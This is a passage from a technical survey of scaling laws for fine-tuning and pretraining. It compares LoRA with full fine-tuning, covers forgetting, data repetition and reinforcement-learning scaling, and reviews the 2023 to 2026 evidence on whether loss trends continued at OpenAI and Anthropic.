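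D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the irreducible loss. X is one other quantity: the model's size, the amount of pretraining data or the number of added trainable parameters. In the multiplicative formula, doubling the model's size removes the same fraction of the reducible loss however much data there is, whereas in the additive Chinchilla formula, a shortage of data limits what a larger model can achieve. The multiplicative formula predicted held-out results slightly better on average, but the additive one was more accurate in several cases.

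The fitted exponents imply the following reductions in the part of the loss above E.

| What doubles | English to German | English to Chinese | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, full fine-tuning | 30% | 21% | 15% |
| Pretraining data, full fine-tuning | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning data, full fine-tuning | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Model size, LoRA | 22% | 19% | 7% |
| Pretraining data, LoRA | 12% | 12% | 5% |
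| Fine-tuning data, LoRA | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| LoRA's trainable parameters | none | 0.3% | none |

Increasing model size helped most in every column. With full fine-tuning, matching the gain from doubling the model's size takes 5 to 11 times as many examples. Raising LoRA's rank from 4 to as much as 128 had almost no effect.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Zhang and colleagues fitted the effect of model size to only four sizes and tested the fit on a fifth, 16 billion parameters. For translation into Chinese, the fit predicted that model's LoRA results poorly, partly because the model's pretraining had been unstable. They varied rank and pretraining data only on the 1-billion-parameter model. They also gave LoRA between 8,000 and 100,000 examples and full fine-tuning between 100,000 and 25 million, so LoRA's low data exponents may partly reflect the smaller datasets.

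They recommend LoRA or prompt tuning for a few thousand examples, LoRA for somewhat more, and full fine-tuning for millions. The crossover points varied too much between tasks to carry over to a new one.

### Choosing a model from small trials

Loss really does fall more slowly on small datasets. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 open models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on between 200 and 1.6 million examples. On logarithmic axes the loss started on a gentle slope and then steepened into the familiar near-straight line. They call the first part the pre-power phase. An ordinary power law, with or without a floor, cannot steepen in this way, so they changed the formula:

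L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

D_l represents what the model learned about the task in pretraining. If D_l = 100 and the exponent β = 0.5, pretraining is equivalent to 10,000 fine-tuning examples, because 10,000^0.5 = 100.

| Examples | Loss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.14 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 |
| 100,000 | 1.36 |
| 1 million | 1.14 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 examples lowers the loss by 9%, but each of the next two tenfold increases lowers it by about 20%. New examples make little difference until there are many of them relative to what the model has already learned. Across all models and datasets, the new formula's typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the old one with the same number of constants.

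A group that tests models on a few hundred examples may therefore pick the wrong one. In one comparison, a 256-million-parameter model had the lowest loss on small samples, but a 124-million-parameter model won on the full dataset. Lin and colleagues' procedure looks for the steep part of the curve:

1. Fine-tune each candidate on the largest sample the group can afford, then on half of it, a quarter and so on.
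2. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of loss and sample size.
3. Stop when a new point lies far off the line, which suggests that the sample has become small enough for the pre-power phase.
4. Extend the line to the full dataset and choose the model with the lowest predicted loss.

Because each sample is half the size of the one before, the trials take at most twice as much compute as training on the largest sample alone. When the largest sample was 1/256 of the data, the chosen model closed 93% to 99% of the gap between the worst candidate and the best. The method does badly when even the largest sample is in the pre-power phase.

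Choosing the largest model worked poorly, because size correlated weakly with results on translation and slightly negatively with results on the other two datasets. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' findings, since their models shared a design and training text, while the models Lin and colleagues tested came from many developers. Choosing a larger model is safer within one family than across families. The ranking may also be partly an artefact, because Lin and colleagues compared losses per token between models with different vocabularies.

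### Mixing and repeating data

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used effective data transferred to decide how much of each kind of data to include. For each kind i, they model the loss as:

L_i = C_i × (N_i + k_i × M_i^α_i)^(−β_i) + E_i

N_i is the number of tokens of that kind, M_i is the number of all other tokens, and the rest are constants fitted to small runs. An optimiser then finds the mixture with the lowest total loss. On average, the resulting mixtures of instructions, mathematics and code gave losses only 0.66% above the best from an exhaustive search. The best proportions changed with the total amount of data, so a mixture that works in a small trial may need adjusting.

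The formula is more useful as a tool than as a measurement of transfer. Li and colleagues fitted five constants to five measurements of each kind of data, so they had no measurements left to check the fit. Taken literally, with all quantities in tokens, their constants imply that 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code are worth fewer than 400 tokens of instructions.

Repeating a small dataset can be surprisingly effective. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues fine-tuned base models on long worked solutions. They held the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different solutions in the training set. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

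| Different solutions | Passes over them | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The gains stopped at about the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training data. A group can watch for this point and stop training there, since the two Qwen models got worse with further repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate to suit the single-pass runs, so poor tuning of those runs does not explain the result.

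Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers within the length limit. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of them after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes, so the result may not carry over to tasks with short answers. New data also remained useful when the compute grew with it. In a test with solutions from a good teacher model, four times as many updates raised the best share of problems solved in several attempts from 55% to 67%.

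The loss on held-out solutions rose while accuracy on the tests improved, which is a problem for every law in this section that predicts loss. A group that stopped training at the lowest held-out loss would have stopped far too early.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In 2021, Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a few tasks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared the two methods on harder tasks. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or about 100 million tokens of questions and answers repeated up to 16 times. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

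The target scores below are the best each method reached, with LoRA at rank 256. The general scores are averages over three tests of common sense and school science, mostly measured at the end of training.

| Training data | Target, full | Target, LoRA | General, full | General, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
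| Mathematics, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA learned much less than full fine-tuning on the large text collections. After 20 billion tokens of code, it had learned about as much as full fine-tuning did from 4 billion. When trained on questions and answers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but for code it did so only at rank 256, far above the usual range. After four passes over the code data, it scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. Reproducing the changes that full fine-tuning made to the model's matrices would take a rank 10 to 100 times the usual one. These results contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that rank hardly matters, although they tested LoRA on tasks that were easier for it and on much smaller datasets.

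*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and Thinking Machines published in September 2025, is more favourable to LoRA. The experiments used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, ranks from 1 to 512, and datasets of instructions and worked reasoning. LoRA matched full fine-tuning step for step when it covered all the layers, especially the large ones outside the attention mechanism, and had enough parameters to hold what the data teaches. When a low-rank run exhausted its capacity, the loss kept falling, but more slowly.

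Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token, which gives a rough estimate of that limit. At rank 256, LoRA adds 0.70 billion parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, enough to store 1.4 billion bits. Memorising Biderman and colleagues' 20 billion tokens would take about 14 times that capacity, so the capacity argument predicts the shortfall on their large text collections. It does not explain their results on code questions. LoRA at rank 64 could store about 350 million bits, nearly five times what the 73 million tokens should require, but it still scored 8 points below full fine-tuning. One difference between the studies is that Thinking Machines judged supervised training by loss, while Biderman and colleagues counted solved problems.

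In some tests, LoRA also did worse relative to full fine-tuning when batches were large, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this mainly affects groups that want to spread a run over many chips. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate is misleading.

LoRA saves less arithmetic at higher ranks. For a square matrix of width d and LoRA matrices of rank r, Thinking Machines estimated that LoRA needs (2d² + 6dr) / 3d² times as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning. At a width of 4,096, this is 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. Difficult tasks may need high ranks, and going from rank 16 to rank 256 reduces the saving from 33% to 21%.

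### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on one task usually makes it worse at others, and the damage is partly predictable. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) measures forgetting by how far the tuned model's predictions have moved from the base model's. With LoRA, forgetting increased linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell, and it followed a shifted power law in the number of trained parameters and the number of steps. Reasoning and safety behaviour both got worse. These results suggest that training for fewer steps or with fewer parameters reduces forgetting mainly because the model learns less of the new task.

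LoRA may still offer a somewhat better trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting old abilities. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA models forgot less than fully fine-tuned models that fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, the trade-off was better with LoRA for code but with full fine-tuning for mathematics. Testing the old abilities after training therefore matters more than the choice of method.

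Developers can also limit forgetting directly. The method in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier abilities, and it recovered about 4 percentage points over plain LoRA. Kopiczko and colleagues found that many passes over a small dataset caused no more forgetting than one pass over a large one.

Training a model on one kind of task with reinforcement learning tends to disturb its other abilities less than training it to imitate worked solutions does. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics. Imitation made Gemma worse on every kind of task outside mathematics and Qwen worse on most. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised scores on some of these tasks and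 lowered them on others, often with opposite effects on the two models.

They explain the difference with a simplified theory in which a language model answers by choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that works, so it preserves much of the base model's tendency to choose some strategies over others, while imitation rewards only the strategies in the demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model, which would explain why Gemma deteriorated more. Under this theory, reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting when the strategies that succeed in training displace those that another task requires.

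### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs another kind of curve, because it usually aims at a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve fitted more reliably than a power law. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the formula as:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

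R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is compute, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, the success rate is 45% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 20,000 and 57% after 100,000. More compute brings the success rate closer to 60%, but to get past 60% the group has to change something that raises A.

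According to the survey, the study behind this formula used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that the base model mattered most. A mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts and 17 billion active parameters needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to outperform an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. *Learning from Less* (2026) summarises similar results for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models learned more from each example, and reusing data up to 25 times was nearly as good as collecting new data.

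The S-curve is a useful description of a given set-up, but not yet a general law. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, so a group with a smaller total budget cannot rely on them. Cheng and colleagues derived similar curves from their theory, and found that how well early training predicted later results depended on the training data and the kind of test. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, go further and argue, based on two video games, that an arbitrary task need not follow any scaling law. Their own laws made good predictions at up to 100 times the compute, but only after they replaced average game scores with a rating based on which agent did better. In one game, the best model size shrank for a while as compute grew.

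A higher success rate can also hide a loss of variety in a model's answers. In most of Cheng and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning made the first answer more likely to be right but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. But that share rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task the base model almost always failed.

LoRA suits reinforcement learning particularly well. Thinking Machines found that even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. A single score at the end of an answer carries roughly one bit of information, however long the answer is. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, while rank 1 adds about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model. LoRA saves memory, but the model still has to generate all 320,000 answers.

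### A small model with much data or a large one with little

Consider a group choosing between a 1-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. For the same compute, the small model can train on eight times as many examples. Zhang and colleagues' constants give these losses, with dataset sizes inside the range they tested:

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
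|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1.01 (4 million examples) | 0.87 (500,000 examples) |
| English to Chinese | 1.31 (8 million) | 1.20 (1 million) |
| Summaries | 1.68 (800,000) | 1.49 (100,000) |

The published constants are rounded, so the gaps between the losses are more reliable than the losses themselves. The large model has the lower loss each time because the exponent for model size is larger than the one for data. To match it, the small model would need about 680 million translation pairs for German (Zhang and colleagues' full dataset had 4.5 million), 160 million for Chinese (theirs had 25 million) and 31 million summaries (theirs had 1.1 million). Collecting examples usually costs money too, which further favours the large model.

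Tuning the large model with LoRA takes nearly the same memory as full fine-tuning of the small one. By the 16-byte rule, full fine-tuning takes 16 GB for the small model and 128 GB for the large one, before activations, while LoRA can tune the large model in about 17 GB. LoRA should also have ample capacity for about 100,000 examples.

The small model is the better choice when people will use the fine-tuned model heavily. The large model needs 14 billion more operations for every token it processes. This extra computation equals all the computation used for fine-tuning once users have run about 43% as many tokens through the model as the small one was fine-tuned on. A translation service could reach that point within days, but a research group that runs a few thousand test questions may never reach it. If the models come from different developers, the larger one is not reliably better, and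 a few fine-tuning trials on samples of increasing size are a better guide than the parameter count.

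## Whether the trends have continued, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, some people have argued that scaling has hit a wall and others that it still works. Both can be right, because they are often talking about different claims:

- Under one training recipe (the same architecture, text and settings), loss follows a fitted curve as compute grows.
- The lowest loss that developers reach keeps falling from year to year.
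- Models with a lower loss can do more.

Testing the scaling curve requires a series of training runs that differ only in scale. A chart of loss by release date doesn't test it, because a developer who stops training larger models will stop making progress even if the curve is right. Benchmark scores don't test it either, because reinforcement learning can raise them without changing the base model's loss.

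### Predicting a large run from small ones

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of the curve. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code it had kept out of training, and the prediction was very accurate.

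GPT-4 was a harder test than GPT-3, which extended the earlier trend by only two orders of magnitude in compute. But OpenAI published neither GPT-4's compute nor the fitted constants, so nobody outside the company could check the fit or reuse it. Companies are also less likely to publish predictions that failed.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports equal-compute experiments at between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, in which the best number of training tokens grew with compute C as C^0.53, close to the Chinchilla result. Extrapolated to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.6 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

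Developers now use fitted curves to choose a model's design as well as its size. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder", a family of mixture-of-experts models with the same proportions and between 12 and 78 layers. The smallest has 365 million active parameters and the largest 35.6 billion. To test a change, the team trains several sizes at a constant number of tokens per active parameter and compares the results with a curve fitted to the current design:

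L = A × C^(−α) + E

Solving this for C gives the compute the current design would need to reach the new design's loss. Dividing that by the compute the new design used gives the efficiency gain. Suppose α is 0.1 and a change lowers the reducible part of the loss by 2%. The efficiency gain is 0.98^(−1/0.1), or 1.22, so the current design would need 22% more compute to match the new one. A difference in loss that is barely visible on a chart can therefore be worth a lot of money, and a small error in E or α can distort the estimate.

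Microsoft AI tests at several sizes because the benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as compute grows. It also measures training time, because a design that needs less arithmetic can still take longer to train. To match one alternative design, the current design would have needed 3% more arithmetic but 18% less time.

The final model, MAI-Base-1, has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. That is nearly 90,000 times the compute for the smallest model on the ladder at 100 tokens per parameter. Microsoft was willing to rely on its curves for a run this large, which is evidence that they work, though a published prediction that came true would be stronger evidence.

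*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI developer Magic, plots loss against compute for a single recipe. Magic measured the loss in bits per byte on reasoning about held-out mathematics problems.

| Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.890 | |
| 10^22 | 0.770 | 13% |
| 10^23 | 0.647 | 16% |
| 10^24 | 0.587 | 9% |

The loss keeps falling over three orders of magnitude, but four runs are too few to determine the shape of the curve. Under a pure power law, the loss would fall by the same percentage with each tenfold step, while under a power law with a floor, the percentage would steadily shrink. The smaller percentage drop at the last step might be the first sign of a floor, or the runs might not be exactly tenfold apart.

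### The crossing point of 2020

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their laws would contradict each other at about 10,000 PF-days of compute. Many training runs have since used more than that. MAI-Base-1 used about 81,000 PF-days, and the largest Llama 3 model used about 440,000.

The contradiction between the 2020 compute and data laws depended on the 2020 advice to put most new compute into larger models. For the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model, that advice gives a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on 670 billion tokens. With so little text, the data law allows a loss no lower than 1.52, but the compute law predicts 1.39. Meta instead trained a model about a fortieth of that size on 23 times as much text, which lowers the data law's limit to 1.12, below the compute law's prediction.

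The 2020 laws are still not fully consistent. The compute law predicts a loss of 1.39 for Meta's Llama 3, but under the parameter law a model with 405 billion parameters cannot get below 1.51, however long it trains. We can't use Llama 3's actual loss to tell which law is wrong, because its text and vocabulary differ from those used in 2020.

The bolder conjecture, that a model at the crossing point may have extracted all the reliable information in text, has failed. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2×10^25 FLOP, more than 20 times the crossing point, and OpenAI's later models predict held-out text better than GPT-4 does.

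### The slowdown debate and GPT-4.5

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining had levelled off. At a conference the next month, he argued that pretraining in its current form would end, because compute keeps growing but the supply of internet data does not.

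OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and said it was the company's largest model yet. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. But o3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 87.3%. Many people took this as proof that scaling had stopped working.

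The loss figures that OpenAI published 21 months later suggest otherwise. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on those figures, reports that GPT-4.5 has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. GPT-4.5's larger size had lowered the loss, as the laws predict. The model disappointed people because reinforcement learning was a much cheaper way to improve mathematics scores.

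The reports of a slowdown were right about OpenAI's main models, which showed very little pretraining progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz points out that the two models differed little in loss, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. Except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka treats the new figures as confirmation that pretraining had never stalled but had become boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the attention. That is a fair description of the period as a whole, though not of OpenAI's main models.

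### Finite text

Sutskever's argument about the internet doesn't depend on how GPT-4.5 performed. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expects developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate.

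The text will run out at a lower level of compute if developers overtrain their models. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters and a training run of 2.7×10^28 FLOP, about 700 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. MAI-Base-1's main training phase used 865 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the same text would run out at about 6×10^26 FLOP, about 16 times the compute of that Llama 3 model.

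Developers can also train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeated text is worth. They kept the additive Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens with an effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4, which sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. For a collection of 1 trillion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

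| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Equivalent in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 2 | 2 trillion | 1.97 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 8 | 8 trillion | 6.6 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion |
| No limit | | 16.4 trillion |

Training on repeated text is nearly as good as training on new text for up to about four passes. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. After 16 passes, a third of the compute is wasted, and after 40, further repetition adds almost nothing.

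Muennighoff and colleagues similarly discount parameters beyond the number that the distinct text would justify, with a constant of about 5.3. Extra parameters therefore lose value sooner than extra passes do, so a developer short of text should increase the number of passes somewhat faster than the model size.

If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so four passes over the data can support about 16 times the compute of one pass. For the 300 trillion tokens above, this raises the limit from 2.7×10^28 to about 4×10^29 FLOP.

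More recent work suggests that the limit depends heavily on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens and as much compute as anyone liked. With standard settings, more passes and more parameters eventually made the model overfit, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. The best weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, turned out to be about 30 times the usual value. With the stronger penalty, larger models kept improving and followed this law:

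L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions of parameters

A single model therefore approaches a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models, while making each one larger, lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The baseline would need about five times as much text to do as well. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, but Kim and colleagues trained a single model an eighth of its size to imitate it, and that model kept 83% of the benefit. The experiments used very little text by current standards, so the prediction from the fitted laws that the gain persists with more text is a large extrapolation.

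In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) fitted the repetition formula to diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Each pass over the text therefore presents a different problem. They found an R* of about 500, so a diffusion model can keep learning from the same text for far longer than an autoregressive model can. However, diffusion models need more compute to reach the same loss, so they are attractive only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

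Developers can also filter the text more strictly and repeat the best part, but this seems to have limits too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, cite evidence that making dozens of passes over a small, carefully filtered collection works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Developers also train on text written by models, but Patel and Han did not test whether this can stretch a collection without hurting the model. Microsoft AI used no such text in pretraining MAI-Base-1 and still had 30 trillion tokens for the main phase, so text had evidently not run out for a model of that size in 2026.

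### OpenAI's loss by release date

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how loss had changed in the leading companies' models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released on 22 November, gives loss figures for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress and eventually to agree on limits based partly on it. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.80 for the best model of 2026. The geometric mean probability of the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to at least 45%.

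In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to loss by release date, excluding an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

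The chart's horizontal axis shows release dates, not compute, so it cannot show whether the scaling law has changed. Suppose a developer's loss is 0.50 above its floor, and this excess shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. If the developer trains nothing larger for three years and then uses ten times the compute within nine months, the loss stays flat and then falls by 0.10, a rate of 0.13 a year. The chart would show a sharp acceleration even though the law had not changed. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training FLOP, which would help to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

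Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, finished around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud arrived almost exactly where METR's line bends. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, which leaves time for one or more larger runs using compute that OpenAI already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

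GPT-4.5 supports part of this account. It had already reached roughly GPT-5.5's loss in early 2025, so the first part of the steep fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI's main models back to that level. The further fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra is new, and the published figures do not show whether it came from more compute, better methods or both. If it came from delayed research and idle chips, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used them up. If AI systems have begun to speed up the research itself, it could continue at this rate or even speed up. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

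The measurements may also be unreliable. The held-out text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits there isn't much of it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. OpenAI also changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the figures do not correct for this, the newer models may look worse than they are, since tokens from a larger vocabulary tend to be longer. That could explain some of the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026 unless the vocabulary changed again.

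Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at predicting text in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one collection mostly did well on the others, so a bias towards code seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, although OpenAI's models could be different.

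### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows it beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. Seeing the decline at a second company makes it less likely to be an accident of OpenAI's codebase. The two companies' loss values can be compared directly only if they use the same held-out text and correct for their different vocabularies.

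Anthropic's chart has the same limitation as OpenAI's, because it also plots loss against time rather than compute. Both charts support the claim that the best loss keeps falling, but the evidence that loss follows a fixed curve as compute grows still comes mainly from controlled runs, such as those behind the GPT-4 prediction.

### Better text or better models

The best loss can fall from year to year even without larger training runs, because developers find ways to get more from the same compute. Patel and Han tried to estimate how much of this improvement came from better training text and how much from better model designs and training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published training recipe and text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to the far larger UltraFineWeb. They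 trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

Comparing the results by loss would be unfair, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. The comparison therefore used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvements in training text between 2019 and 2025 were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvements in models to using 3.7 times as much.

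The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so better text helped old recipes about as much as new ones. If the gains multiply, the total improvement is 44-fold over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

Most of the gain from data must have come from better text rather than more of it. Under the Chinchilla rule, a compute-optimal model at 10^19 FLOP has about 290 million parameters and needs only 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 2019 collection contained. The choice of benchmark may also inflate the gain from data. Some of the newer collections use classifiers trained to pick out text that improves a model's performance, and these collections could show a larger gain on a question-answering test than on a broader one.

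The result may not hold for the largest models. The experiments used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute, and Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which is a problem for an overtrained model that needs trillions of tokens.

They also think that the factor of 3.7 understates the value of better model designs. Much of the research on design made larger training runs possible by keeping training stable and reducing the memory and time that long contexts need. An experiment with small models does not measure this benefit.

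In a larger-scale comparison of complete recipes, Magic estimated from its fit that its own recipe would need 15 times less compute than Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model, to reach the same loss on mathematical reasoning, and 127 times less than DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are a company's figures for its own method on one kind of text, and a developer who trains on more mathematics will do better on mathematics. They still show why a formula fitted to one recipe should not be used to predict the loss of another. For a group that fine-tunes models, a more efficient recipe could mean a smaller base model of the same quality that needs less memory and compute.

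### What a lower loss says about ability

OpenAI also tried to predict what GPT-4 would be able to do. It used HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For groups of problems of similar difficulty, it fitted this relationship:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The predictions were good for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Some abilities did not follow a smooth trend. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

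Meta made a similar prediction for Llama 3. It first used compute to predict the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. The prediction was only slightly below the 405-billion-parameter model's actual score on the ARC Challenge science questions. Both companies were predicting results for models trained in much the same way as the smaller ones, and loss should be most informative under those conditions. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

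Loss is a much weaker guide to capability when models differ in their reinforcement learning. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason. Their pretraining losses were almost equal, but o3's capability score was 149 and GPT-4o's was 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes the same change across the industry. From April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared, the best scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose nearly twice as fast as before. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat for most of the next two years, so anyone who tracked only pretraining would have missed this acceleration.

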